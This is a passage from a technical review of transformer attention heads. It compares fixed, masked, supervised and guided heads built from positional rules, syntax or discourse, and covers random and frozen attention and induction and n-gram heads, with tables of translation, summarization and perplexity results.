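Raganato and colleagues never fixed the decoder, and You and colleagues fixed encoder and decoder self-attention together, so neither paper shows which of the two can be fixed with less harm. A later experiment by Loem, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Are Neighbors Enough?*, suggests that it is the decoder. They replaced self-attention with modules that combine a few neighbouring tokens using trained weights that stay the same for every sentence. On English–German with 4.5 million training sentences, BLEU rose from 26.02 to 26.46 when they replaced decoder self-attention and was 25.95 when they replaced encoder self-attention. These modules are more flexible than fixed heads because their weights are trained.

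Neither 2020 paper compared its rules with random fixed patterns. Weiqiu You and colleagues mention a preliminary test in which encoder heads that read evenly from the whole sentence performed similarly to heads that read single tokens. This suggests that, at least in the encoder, the exact rule may matter less than having some way to pass information between tokens.

The texts were also short, with most of the datasets averaging 26 to 29 tokens per source sentence. At that length, six layers of narrow heads can carry information across much of a sentence. Translation research has since moved to longer texts and different models. Kocmi et al. (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe test sets made of whole documents. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, used large language models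 to write candidate translations and choose among them. Most such models have no separate encoder, the part where fixed heads harm translation least. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, cite both 2020 papers as precedents for testing fixed heads in language models.

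## Can heads be held to syntax, discourse or word rarity?

The patterns so far depend only on the text itself, so a program can find the previous token, a repeated word or the end of a sentence without knowing any grammar. Letting a verb read from its subject is harder because it requires first running a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure. A rule about rare words needs word counts from a large collection of texts.

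Researchers have imposed such patterns, from strictest to loosest, by fixing a head's weights, masking out all words outside the pattern, training a head to find the right word, and adding a temporary penalty for straying from the pattern. With the looser methods, you know less about the finished head, but most of them don't need a separate parser once the model is in use.

### Fixed heads: discourse trees

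*Do We Really Need That Many Parameters In Transformer For Extractive Summarization?* (Xiao, Huber and Carenini, 2020) builds attention matrices from discourse trees. A discourse tree divides a document into clause-like fragments and joins neighbouring fragments into larger and larger passages until one passage covers the whole document. At each join, the tree marks which side matters more.

BERT first turns each fragment, or each sentence, into a single vector. The heads then move information between these units instead of between words. An average CNN/DM article has 70 fragments or 27 sentences. Xiao and colleagues tried three ways of turning the tree into a matrix:

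- Single parent: each fragment reads only from the fragment it depends on, with a weight of 1.
- Shared levels: a fragment's weight on another grows with the number of levels at which both belong to the same passage.
- Shared levels and importance: the same count, but a level counts double if the shared passage is the more important side of its join.

Suppose a text has four fragments, with the first two forming one passage and the last two another. Fragment 1 shares three levels with itself, two with fragment 2, and one each with fragments 3 and 4. Dividing by the total of 7 gives weights of 0.43, 0.29, 0.14 and 0.14.

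The table shows ROUGE-1 on CNN/DM.

| Attention between units | Fragments | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Eight learned heads | 41.02 | 41.82 |
| One learned head | 40.92 | 41.71 |
| Fixed, shared levels | 40.80 | 41.64 |
| Fixed, shared levels and importance | 40.76 | 41.64 |
| Fixed, single parent | 40.43 | 41.44 |
| Fixed, random weights | 40.36 | 41.27 |
| Each unit reads only itself | 39.89 | 40.97 |

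Attention between units adds only about one point here, and the shared-levels matrix recovers four fifths of that gain. A random fixed matrix recovers 35% to 42%, so part of the gain comes from having any connection between units. Weights based on the tree add about 0.4 points more than random weights. Li and colleagues' summarization experiments had no random-matrix control.

In this set-up, replacing one learned head with the tree only cuts the model from 9.9 million to 9.7 million parameters, because the feed-forward parts hold most of them. In a second set-up with larger heads and smaller feed-forward parts, the shared-levels model scored 41.68 on sentences with 3.2 million parameters, against 41.45 for eight learned heads with 27 million. With 1,000 training articles, trees improved results only in the second set-up, although Xiao and colleagues had expected them to help most when data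 is scarce.

This design gives the strongest guarantee. Once you have the tree for an article, you know every attention weight exactly.

### Masked heads: five roles

*Multi-Head Self-Attention with Role-Guided Masks* (Wang, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) bases its masks on roles that earlier studies observed in learned heads. Each layer has five masked heads, one per role, and either one or three ordinary learned heads.

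A dependency parse gives every token except one a parent. In "The old photo hid a crack .", "The" and "old" depend on "photo", "a" depends on "crack", and "photo", "crack" and the full stop depend on the verb "hid", which has no parent. The table shows which tokens "hid" may attend to under each mask, assuming that "crack" is the rarest word.

| Mask | Permitted sources | For "hid" |
|---|---|---|
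| Rare words | The rarest 10% of the sentence's tokens | "crack" |
| Separators | Special markers and common punctuation | "." |
| Dependency links | Words linked to it in the parse | "photo", "crack", "." |
| Major relations | Words linked to it as subject, direct object, adjective or adverb | "photo", "crack" |
| Window | Itself and its two neighbours | "photo", "hid", "a" |

The full mask for dependency links, with rows and columns in the order of the sentence, is

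$$M^{\text{dep}}=\begin{pmatrix}-\infty&-\infty&0&-\infty&-\infty&-\infty&-\infty\\-\infty&-\infty&0&-\infty&-\infty&-\infty&-\infty\\0&0&-\infty&0&-\infty&-\infty&-\infty\\-\infty&-\infty&0&-\infty&-\infty&0&0\\-\infty&-\infty&-\infty&-\infty&-\infty&0&-\infty\\-\infty&-\infty&-\infty&0&0&-\infty&-\infty\\-\infty&-\infty&-\infty&0&-\infty&-\infty&-\infty\end{pmatrix}$$

The mask permits 12 of 49 entries. This version assumes that links work in both directions and that words don't attend to themselves. Wang, Hansen and colleagues don't specify either point.

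The mask for major relations would keep only six of these entries, leaving "The", "a" and the full stop with nothing to read from. Like the first token in a previous-token head, these words need an extra rule, which the paper doesn't give. Its wording could also mean that every word may read from any word that takes part in a major relation, in which case no row would be empty for this sentence.

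A mask guarantees less than a fixed matrix, because the head still decides how to divide its attention among the permitted words.

### Does the gain from role masks hold up?

On WMT16 English–German translation, the masked model scored 38.8 BLEU, compared with 34.3 for an ordinary transformer. It also beat the ordinary transformer on all six classification datasets, and matched or beat every other model it was compared with.

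| Dataset | Task | Ordinary transformer | Best rival | Five masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | Product reviews | 82.0 | 84.2 | 84.4 |
| TREC | Question types | 91.8 | 93.1 | 93.6 |
| SUBJ | Subjective or objective | 93.2 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| MPQA | Opinions | 88.6 | 89.9 | 90.7 |
| MR | Film reviews | 77.7 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| SST | Film reviews | 81.8 | 83.8 | 84.2 |

The margins over the best rivals are small. On TREC, the difference is two or three of the 500 test questions. Wang, Hansen and colleagues took the scores of three of the six rival classifiers, and four of the five rival BLEU scores, from other papers, where the training settings may have differed.

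They ran the ordinary transformer themselves, so it is the better comparison. But they chose the masked model's depth from four options and its number of learned heads from two, and picking the best of eight versions can raise a score by luck. They list only training and test sets and don't state which data they used to choose. They also mention a gate that weighs the heads when combining them, which would be a second difference from the ordinary transformer.

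The gain of 4.5 from role masks in translation is the hardest to believe. Bugliarello and Okazaki (2019), in *Enhancing Machine Translation with Dependency-Aware Self-Attention*, trained several syntax-aware models and an ordinary transformer on the same WMT16 task. The ordinary model scored 33.0. Heads that favour words near each word's syntactic parent raised the score to 33.9, and a head trained to find the parent raised it to 33.6. The role-mask gain is five times the larger of these two gains. The masks may have helped, but better tuning could explain much of the difference.

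In the ablation, Wang, Hansen and colleagues replaced one masked head at a time with an ordinary one and averaged accuracy over the classification sets. Every replacement lowered accuracy, and replacing the major-relations head lowered it most. This is surprising because, on the first reading of the rule, the dependency-links head can attend to all the same words. If the result is reliable, the benefit comes from restricting attention to subjects, objects and modifiers rather than from making them available. They report the drops only in a chart, with no measure of spread, and did no ablation for translation.

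### Syntax masks in newer models

*Grammatically-Guided Sparse Attention for Efficient and Interpretable Transformers* (Pratyush, 2026) uses a simpler mask based on parts of speech. For example, adjectives may attend to nouns, and verbs to nouns, pronouns and adverbs. On film-review sentences, a two-layer BERT scored 82.00% with or without the mask. Adding a bonus of 5 to the attention scores of favoured pairs, instead of forbidding the others, gave 81.65%, a difference of three sentences out of 872. Training took 16% longer with the mask, because the program had to tag every text and build the masks.

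*A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested stricter masks in models that generate text. The training text had labels marking where each phrase opens and closes. Under the full mask, the closing label gathers information from the parts of its phrase, and later tokens can attend only to this summary, not to the words in the phrase. The table compares the average ROUGE score on a summarization task with perplexity.

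| Model | 100M parameters: ROUGE | Perplexity | 500M parameters: ROUGE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, ordinary heads | 22.02 | 15.37 | 23.11 | 14.03 |
| Phrase labels, ordinary heads | 23.03 | 14.71 | 23.59 | 13.95 |
| Phrase labels, half the heads masked | 22.16 | 14.48 | 23.31 | 13.79 |
| Phrase labels, all heads masked | 20.15 | 16.41 | 20.67 | 15.47 |

Masking every head gave worse perplexity and worse summaries than plain text. Masking half of them gave the best perplexity but worse summaries than labels alone. The unmasked heads can presumably attend to the exact words that the masked ones can't.

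At 1 billion parameters, Wang, Tu and colleagues tested only unmasked models. Models with phrase labels averaged 55.88% on eleven tasks, and models with a similar number of dummy tokens averaged 55.80%. The labels still did better on tests of grammar, but much of their general benefit at this size seems to come from the extra computing steps that any added token provides.

### Supervised heads: training a head to parse

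Strubell, Verga and colleagues (2018), in *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling*, trained one head to find each word's parent by itself. Their task was to work out who did what to whom in a sentence. The head computes its weights with queries, keys and an additional trained matrix $U$, and training treats each weight as a probability:

$$P(\text{parent of } t \text{ is } q)=A_{tq},\qquad A=\text{softmax}(QUK^T)$$

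The training loss includes $-\log A_{tq}$ for the correct parent $q$. The penalty is 0.69 if the head gives the correct parent a weight of 0.5, and 0.05 if the weight is 0.95. The other heads in the layer learn freely.

During training, Strubell and colleagues replace the head's attention matrix with the human-annotated parse, so the later layers learn to rely on a correct parse. In use, the head can supply its own parse, or someone can overwrite its attention weights with a better parser's output without retraining the model. The table gives F1 scores on news and on text of a different kind.

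| Model | News | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| No syntax | 83.72 | 71.51 |
| Head's own parse | 83.61 | 71.91 |
| Stronger parser's output | 84.99 | 74.66 |

With its own parses, the head does no better on news than a model without syntax. The gain comes from using an external parser's output instead, which makes the supervised head a fixed one. On a separate development set, human-annotated parses raised F1 to 86.81, compared with 82.39 without syntax, so most of the possible gain depends on better parsing. When Strubell and colleagues used richer pretrained word vectors, the external parser's advantage over no syntax on news shrank from 1.27 points to 0.81.

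Supervising a head doesn't guarantee that it will be right on any particular sentence, but you can measure how often it is. This head found the correct syntactic parent for 94.9% of words in news and 90.3% in the other text.

### Nudged heads: a penalty that fades

Deshpande and Narasimhan (2020), in *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers*, penalised heads for departing from simple patterns, such as reading from the next, previous or first token. None of these patterns needs a parser. For a guided head with attention matrix $H$ and target pattern $P$, the penalty is the sum of squared differences:

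$$L_{\text{guide}}=\sum_{i,j}(H_{ij}-P_{ij})^2$$

The guidance term is added to the ordinary training loss with a weight that falls steadily to zero, so the guided heads are no longer held to the pattern by the end of training. In most experiments, half the heads in each layer were guided.

Guiding the heads mainly made training easier. After one day, a 16-layer English model had a loss of 2.5 with guidance and 6.5 without it. In five of nine combinations of language and size, only the guided model trained successfully. When both models trained successfully, guidance often helped only slightly. For example, the two 12-layer English models scored 79.0 and 78.9 on one language-understanding test.

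*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a similar effect on toy problems. A small model had made almost no progress after 10,000 steps, but it learned the task in under 1,000 when the experimenters raised the attention scores of the correct pattern.

On a large English–German translation dataset, Deshpande and Narasimhan's guided model had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary one, but its BLEU score was also lower, at 23.34 compared with 26.24. They call the scores comparable, but a gap of almost three points seems too large for that.

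Heads appear to keep the patterns after the penalty is removed. Deshpande and Narasimhan looked for a head that links a pronoun or other mention to what it refers to, such as "her" to "the CEO". The best head was right 68% of the time in an ordinary model, 50% in an untrained network and only 28% in a model with half its heads guided. Even the unguided heads in that model had not learned to make these links, yet the model predicted hidden words better than the ordinary one.

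Yoshida, Someya and Oseki (2024), in *Tree-Planted Transformers*, guided a head towards syntax in a model that generates text. The head's target weight on each earlier word shrinks exponentially with the number of parse links between that word and the one being predicted. For three words at distances 1, 2 and 3, the targets are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Guiding one head out of 144 raised accuracy on a grammar test from 71.7% to 77.1%, and guiding more heads worked less well. Using random distances instead gave 69.0%, so the gain came from syntax and not from the training penalty used to guide the head. The model needs a parser only during training.

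*GiLT* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts attention scores using a graph that the model builds as it writes. Accuracy on a similar test rose from 72.1% to 79.7% with graphs of meaning relations, such as who performs an action, but only to 72.3% with ordinary dependency trees. The type of structure may therefore matter as much as how strictly it constrains the head.

A nudge offers the weakest guarantee, because someone has to inspect the finished head to see what it does. Even a nudge that shifts attention as intended may not change the model's behavior as intended. In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a penalty on attention to images raised the share of attention on instructions above 90% in robot-control models, but in two of the four models the instructions still didn't control the robot's actions.

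### When the parser is wrong

A parser can attach a word to the wrong parent, and a fixed or masked head will then read from the wrong place, which training can't correct. Positional rules can be unhelpful, but they avoid this error because the previous token is always known. Results from Wang, Tu and colleagues suggest that a syntactic mask can also be too strict even when the parse is right.

The parsers in these experiments made many mistakes. The discourse parser scored an F1 of 86.0 for finding passages but only 72.4 for deciding which side of a join matters more. This may partly explain why the importance labels didn't help summarization in the first set-up. The single-parent matrix is especially vulnerable to these mistakes, because one wrong link misdirects all of a fragment's attention. Xiao and colleagues attribute its weaker scores to the all-or-nothing weights.

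Strubell and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They grouped sentences by whether the head's own parse and the stronger parser's were completely correct, then compared average F1.

| Completely correct parse | Share of sentences | No syntax | Own parse | Stronger parser | Human-annotated parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 26% | 79.29 | 79.51 | 79.03 | 79.61 |
| Only the head's own | 4% | 75.97 | 79.69 | 77.73 | 81.41 |
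| Only the stronger parser's | 12% | 75.14 | 74.33 | 76.96 | 78.38 |
| Neither | 56% | 75.08 | 75.00 | 76.52 | 80.47 |

When only the head's own parse was wrong, the model did slightly worse than one without syntax, and replacing that parse with the correct one from the stronger parser gained 2.6 points. The later layers had received only correct parses during training, so nothing in training pushed them to rely less on the parse.

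Bugliarello and Okazaki note that parsers become much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. To keep the model from depending completely on the parser, they randomly ignore some words' parents during training. *StructFormer*, one of the models in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025), doesn't use a separate parser. It learns its own tree while guessing hidden words and uses that tree to limit what each head can read. This avoids the parser's mistakes, but it also means that nobody chooses the pattern in advance.

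A wrong link matters less if the rest of the network can work around it. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) tested this in GPT-2 with sentences like "The flower by the bed is", forcing the four heads that usually connect verbs to their subjects to attend to "bed". The paper measured whether the model still preferred continuations that suit a flower, such as "blooming", on a scale from 0 (it treats the bed as the subject) to 1 (it treats the flower as the subject). The average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. GPT-2 had learned without an imposed parse and had other ways to identify the subject, whereas Strubell and colleagues had trained their later layers to rely on a single head.

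## What do fixed heads cost in language models that generate text?

When Timkey and Linzen forced four GPT-2 heads to read from the wrong noun, the model kept most of its preference for the right one, so imposing attention on some heads can leave a language model's behavior largely intact. The effect depends on how many heads change and on whether the new pattern takes the words into account. Giving a quarter of the heads the same attention matrix for every text raises perplexity by less than 1%, while giving every head a random matrix can more than double it. Hand-written rules about repeated words, however, have lowered perplexity.

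### Trained, random and averaged matrices

Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizer*, extended the positional rules from translation encoders to whole models. They replaced the scores in every self-attention head with a table of random numbers $R$, so that the head computes

$$\text{softmax}(R)\,V$$

and reads from the same positions in every text. In one version, training adjusts the table. In another, the table stays random. A third version predicts a token's weights from that token's own vector, without comparing it with the tokens it might read from. The table gives their perplexities on a standard language-modelling dataset.

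| Where the attention weights come from | Parameters | Perplexity | Compared with ordinary heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys (ordinary heads) | 70M | 38.21 | |
| One trained table for all texts | 58M | 40.60 | +6% |
| One random table, never trained | 53M | 50.52 | +32% |
| The reading token alone | 53M | 40.88 | +7% |
| The reading token alone, mixed with ordinary scores | 70M | 37.27 | −2% |

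Training turned the random tables into something like a hand-written rule, with most of the weight in a window of nearby tokens. On a task of filling in missing text, the trained-table model ran only 9% more training steps per second than the ordinary transformer, and its perplexity was about 11% higher. The 60% speedup that Tay and colleagues highlight is relative to a convolutional network.

In 2022, Hassid and colleagues introduced PAPA, a method that replaces a trained encoder's attention matrices with averages over a reference collection of texts. According to *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025), the PAPA variants that used no reference texts performed poorly.

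### Where random attention fails

Dong, Noci and colleagues wanted to know which abilities of a language model depend on trained attention. They compared an ordinary decoder with two altered ones:

- Frozen-QK leaves the query and key matrices at their random starting values. The model still computes its attention weights from the text, so these are not fixed heads.
- MixiT gives each head a random matrix that is the same for every text and never changes. Each token keeps its own vector and adds small random amounts, positive or negative, of the values of other tokens.

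The perplexities in the table are conversions from the logarithms in the paper, assuming natural logarithms. The other rows show accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text (perplexity) | 16.1 | 21.5 | 41.7 |
| Educational web text (perplexity) | 21.1 | 23.6 | 59.1 |
| Looking up a pair in a list | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Several lookups in a row | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
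| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |

In the lookup task, the model reads a list of up to 30 pairs of symbols, followed by the first symbol of one pair, and has to supply its partner. The partner can be anywhere in the list, but the last token in MixiT always receives the same blend of positions. With a review, by contrast, you can tell whether the reviewer was pleased from almost any blend of its words. Dong, Noci and colleagues therefore propose MixiT as a quick test of whether a task requires looking things up in the text.

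Next-word prediction clearly gets worse without fully trained attention heads. MixiT's perplexity is 2.6 to 2.8 times that of the ordinary model, so the paper's claim that it comes close is generous. Frozen-QK does much better, but its perplexity is still 12% higher than the ordinary model's on one dataset and 34% higher on the other. Random query and key matrices can work because training still shapes the vectors that enter them.

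MixiT tests the most extreme case by replacing every head. Some heads in an ordinary model have attention that hardly depends on the text, and replacing only those should reduce performance less.

### Freezing the steadiest heads halfway through training

Li, Tai and colleagues tested this in language models trained from scratch. Their method, Selective Attention Freezing, has five steps:

1. Train the model normally for half of the planned updates.
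2. Pause, run a few texts through the model (32 texts of 4,096 tokens in the main experiments) and record every head's attention matrix on each text.
3. Score each head by how much its matrix varies from text to text, and pick the quarter of all heads with the lowest scores.
4. Replace each chosen head's matrix with its average over the recorded texts.
5. Train for the remaining updates. The frozen matrices no longer change, but the value paths and all the other heads do.

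For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, the score is

$$s_{\ell h}=\frac{1}{(N-1)\,T^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\lVert A^{(n)}_{\ell h}-\hat A_{\ell h}\big\rVert_F^2$$

where $N$ is the number of texts, $T$ is their length in tokens, $A^{(n)}$ is the head's matrix on text $n$, and $\hat A$ is its average matrix. The double bars with the subscript $F$ mean that one squares every entry of the difference and adds them up. The average is the best fixed choice by this measure, because no other single matrix has a smaller total squared difference from the recorded ones.

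The score makes heads that spread their attention thinly look steadier than they are. Suppose one head puts all of a token's attention on a single source in one text and on a different source in another. That row contributes 1 to the sum after dividing by $N-1$. If a second head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 sources, and these also change completely between the texts, its row contributes only 0.001, because squaring makes small weights negligible. The second head looks a thousand times steadier even though its attention changes just as much.

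Storing the averages is a problem for long texts. A decoder's matrix for 4,096 tokens has about 8.4 million entries that aren't zero by default, and for a million tokens one matrix would take about 2 terabytes. Li, Tai and colleagues therefore approximate each matrix with two lists of $T$ numbers. The list $\alpha$ says how attractive each position is, and $\rho$ says how attractive each distance is:

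$$\hat P(i,j)=\frac{e^{\alpha(j)+\rho(i-j)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{i}e^{\alpha(k)+\rho(i-k)}}\quad\text{for } j\le i$$

For example, let $\alpha$ be 1 for the first token and 0 elsewhere, and let $\rho$ be 2 for a distance of one and 0 otherwise. The third token then has scores of 1, 2 and 0 for tokens 1, 2 and 3, which give weights of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. With a very large $\rho$ at distance one, the formula becomes the previous-token pattern. The formula can't produce the matching-token or intra-sentence pattern, since those depend on the words. Using the approximation instead of storing the full average changed the final perplexity by less than 0.014%.

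### The price in perplexity and the gain in speed

The table shows the effects of freezing on models of 124 million and about 1 billion parameters. The speed column compares the speed of training updates after the freeze with that of an ordinary model that already uses fast attention software.

| Model | Text length | Heads frozen | Perplexity | Update speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 4,096 | 25% | +0.77% | 1.056× |
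| 124M | 4,096 | 50% | +2.49% | 1.119× |
| 124M | 8,192 | 25% | +0.58% | 1.030× |
| 124M | 16,384 | 25% | +0.45% | 1.025× |
| 1B | 8,192 | 25% | +0.51% | 1.068× |
| 1B | 8,192 | 50% | +2.03% | 1.167× |

Doubling the number of frozen heads makes the loss in performance three to four times as large, as expected if the heads that do the least harm when frozen are frozen first. After fine-tuning on three tasks, the 124M models with frozen heads differed from ordinary models by less than 0.8 percentage points in accuracy, though one of the tasks was a reading test on which even the ordinary model did barely better than guessing.

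The timing of the freeze matters mainly near the end of training. Freezing a quarter of the heads between 25% and 60% of the way through training worsened results by 0.66% to 0.72%. Freezing them at 75% worsened results by 0.94%, and freezing them after the last update worsened results by 8.2%. The rest of the model evidently needs some training to adjust. Larger models may tolerate a late freeze better. Freezing 10% of the heads in the finished Qwen3-4B model, with no further training, lowered accuracy on five tests by an average of 0.37 points, but freezing 30% lowered it by 4.79 points.

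A frozen head skips the scores and the softmax but still averages values over all earlier tokens, which limits the time saved. In the 1B model, each update after the freeze takes 6.4% less time, but the freeze comes halfway through training, so the whole run is at most 3.2% shorter. Li, Tai and colleagues also trained the 124M models for equal time instead of on equal amounts of text. The model with a quarter of its heads frozen had time for about 100 extra updates on top of 5,000, but these did not make up for the freezing, and its perplexity was still 0.46% higher than the ordinary model's.

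Fixed heads may save time when the trained model is used. The frozen 124M models processed prompts 9% to 12% faster than ordinary models when they handled 64 at a time, but they were slower with a single prompt and when fine-tuning on short sentences. The timings cover reading the prompt but not generating the answer token by token, which is where a chatbot spends much of its time.

### Random heads, random patterns and no heads at all

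Li, Tai and colleagues ran several control experiments. The table shows the rise in perplexity over an ordinary model, averaged over three training runs. The first figure is 0.66%, not 0.77%, because these runs are separate from the ones above.

| Treatment | 25% of heads, equal text | 50%, equal text | 25%, equal time | 50%, equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the steadiest heads | 0.66% | 2.50% | 0.46% | 1.91% |
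| Freeze randomly chosen heads to their own averages | 1.28% | 3.63% | 1.24% | 2.78% |
| Remove the steadiest heads entirely | 0.81% | 3.03% | 0.11% | 0.98% |

The choice of which heads to freeze matters much more than the choice of pattern. With 25% of heads frozen, choosing them at random about doubles the loss. Li, Tai and colleagues compared five kinds of matrix at the same percentage, including one with random preferences for positions and distances, and the loss was between 0.66% and 0.78% for all five. Letting training continue to adjust $\alpha$ and $\rho$ lowered perplexity by only 0.01% and made updates 12% slower.

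Removing the same heads is only slightly worse than freezing them when both models are trained on the same amount of text. At 25% of heads, perplexity rises only 0.14 percentage points less with freezing than with removal. Removal also saves more time, because a removed head has no values to average, and the pruned models performed better when training time was equal.

Pruning looks even better if one chooses the heads specifically for pruning. Li, Tai and colleagues scored each head by how much a small change in the head's output affects the model's error, and removed the lowest-scoring quarter after 5,000 ordinary updates. After another 2,500, perplexity was 1.3% above the ordinary model's, compared with 1.6% for freezing. In the 1B model, freezing gave very slightly lower perplexity (12.509 against 12.529), but they trained each version only once.

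The best argument for keeping the frozen heads is the result on associative recall, a test in which the model reads pairs of symbols and must recall the partner of a given symbol. Li, Tai and colleagues trained models on texts with eight pairs and tested them on texts of the same length with up to 64. At 64 pairs, the model with frozen heads was right 54% of the time, the ordinary model 26%, and the two pruned models 27% and 29%. The pruned models had no more learned heads than the model with frozen heads, so having fewer learned heads can't explain its advantage.

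The gain is fragile, though. It comes from models frozen after 5,000 updates and varied a lot between runs, with a standard error of almost 9 points. Models frozen at 2,500 updates scored 28%, against 24% for ordinary ones. Freezing heads in a model that had already learned the task brought no consistent benefit, and there was no gain on longer texts with eight pairs. MixiT scored 11% on a similar lookup task, which shows that fixed matrices can't do recall alone. Fixed matrices seem to help the remaining learned heads with recall, but nobody has shown how.

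### Easy to fix is not easy to name

These experiments fixed heads to measured average patterns, not to patterns written down in advance. The heads that can be frozen with the least loss of performance look quite unlike the kinds that researchers have named.

Li, Tai and colleagues measured how widely each head spreads its attention with a normalised entropy,

$$H=\frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i}p_j\log p_j}{\log i}$$

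where $p_j$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. It is 0 if all the weight is on one token and 1 if the weight is even. The frozen heads averaged 0.837, and the other heads 0.678 after weighting to match the same layers. For the 3,000th token of a text, those values correspond to an even spread over about 810 tokens and about 230 tokens. The frozen heads also put only 19% of their attention on the latest 64 tokens, compared with 41% for the others, and almost none on the first token.

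A perfect previous-token head has an entropy of 0 and puts all its attention nearby. Its variance is also 0, so the procedure would freeze it first if training produced one. But training mostly produced vague heads in the early layers. The two lists for such a head describe it completely, with 8,192 numbers for a text of 4,096 tokens, but a reader learns almost nothing about what the head does from a short description like "reads a little from hundreds of earlier tokens".

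The heads that do the least damage when frozen aren't the most constant ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a head's weights depart from their average in proportional terms. It is 0.69 for both changeable heads in the earlier example, whether they read from one source or 1,000. Freezing heads selected by this score raised perplexity by 1.07%, compared with 0.67% for the variance score. In Qwen3-4B, the low-variance heads were about twice as changeable by divergence as the heads selected by divergence, yet freezing them did less damage. Apparently it matters little where a head reads from, as long as it reads from many places. How widely a head spreads its attention isn't the only factor, because variance still predicted the damage from freezing among heads of similar entropy in the same layer.

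The matching-token rule is at the opposite extreme. It is easy to state, but its attention matrix is different for every text, so averaging the matrices would erase the pattern. Rules like that need a head whose attention depends on the words.

### How an induction head works

The most important named pattern in language models depends on the words in the same way. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and reads from the token that followed it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work credited this mechanism with most of a transformer's ability to learn new associations from its prompt.

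When the model has to predict the next token after "Dr Okafor arrived . Dr", the mechanism needs two heads in different layers.

1. A previous-token head in an early layer adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. "Okafor" now carries the information "comes after Dr", and "arrived" carries "comes after Okafor".
2. In a later layer, the last "Dr" sends out a query for a token that comes after "Dr". The key of "Okafor" matches, so the head reads from there, and its value path passes on "Okafor" as the prediction.

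The matching-token pattern can't do this in a decoder. It would make the last "Dr" attend to the first "Dr", which can't attend to later tokens and so contains nothing about "Okafor". The previous-token pattern, which did little for summarizers by itself, helps by passing information about the first "Dr" to "Okafor". A later head can then use that information to attend from the last "Dr" to "Okafor", so the previous-token pattern's contribution only shows when both heads are considered together.

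Muşat and colleagues trained a model with two layers of one head each on a task of this kind and found the same two steps in its weights. They then proved that, in a simplified version of the model, training can change only 19 quantities, however large the model is. Three of these make up the induction head, and a model in which only those three could change learned the task slightly faster than one in which all 19 could. They also showed that the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the length of the text, a delay that a hand-built head would avoid.

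### Building the rule into a language model

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) built such heads in *In-Context Language Learning*. They first trained transformers on small artificial languages. Each problem showed 10 to 20 strings that a randomly generated machine had produced, and the model had to continue in the same language. In one eight-layer model with a single head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token, which together gave each token a record of the two before it. The head in layer 5 then attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the latest pair.

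Akyürek and colleagues call this an n-gram head, after the old statistical method of predicting a word from the few words before it. Their hand-written version matches the last $n$ tokens directly:

$$A(n)_{ij}\propto\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_{i-k}=x_{j-k-1}\text{ for } k=0,\dots,n-1 \text{ and } j<i\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

(Their printed formula counts $k$ from 1 to $n$, which would leave out the current token. The version here follows their description in words.) Consider the text

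a b c e b d a b

in which the last token is the second "b" to follow an "a". With $n=1$, the head looks for every earlier "b" and reads equally from "c" and "d". With $n=2$, it looks for "a b" and reads only from "c". This is a fixed head, because a rule computes its weights without queries or keys. The rule can see the tokens themselves, so it doesn't need a previous-token head underneath.

The rest of the layer is trainable. It computes

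$$h'_t=W_1h_t+W_2\sum_j A(n)_{tj}\,h_j$$

where $W_1$ processes the token's own vector and $W_2$ processes what the head has read.

Akyürek and colleagues added these heads to models of 340 million parameters and trained them on 7 billion tokens of ordinary text. They replaced two layers, one near the start and one near the end, each with a set of three n-gram layers for matches of one, two and three tokens. Each n-gram layer had its own feed-forward part, and each set had as many parameters as the layer it replaced. RetNet and GLA, the other two models in the table, keep a running summary of the text instead of using full attention.

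| Model | Perplexity without n-gram heads | With n-gram heads | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.96 | 15.82 | −6.7% |
| RetNet | 16.55 | 15.86 | −4.2% |
| GLA | 15.65 | 15.24 | −2.6% |

The transformer gained the most, though it can learn heads of this kind on its own. Akyürek and colleagues take this as a sign that models of this size don't learn n-gram matching well from ordinary text. If so, the advantage may shrink in larger models with more training, which they didn't test. The effect was much larger on the artificial languages. With 2,500 training problems, GLA's accuracy rose from 53% to 95% and RetNet's from 80% to 94%, while an unmodified transformer reached 93%.

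Replacing two layers with six makes the network deeper, which alone may lower perplexity. Akyürek and colleagues partly checked this for GLA by training a version in which all six layers matched only one token. It had the same depth but improved perplexity by only 0.7%, so most of GLA's gain came from the longer matches. They report no such check for the transformer, whose 6.7% improvement is the main result, and no version with random patterns in place of matching ones.

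### Exact matches and partial ones

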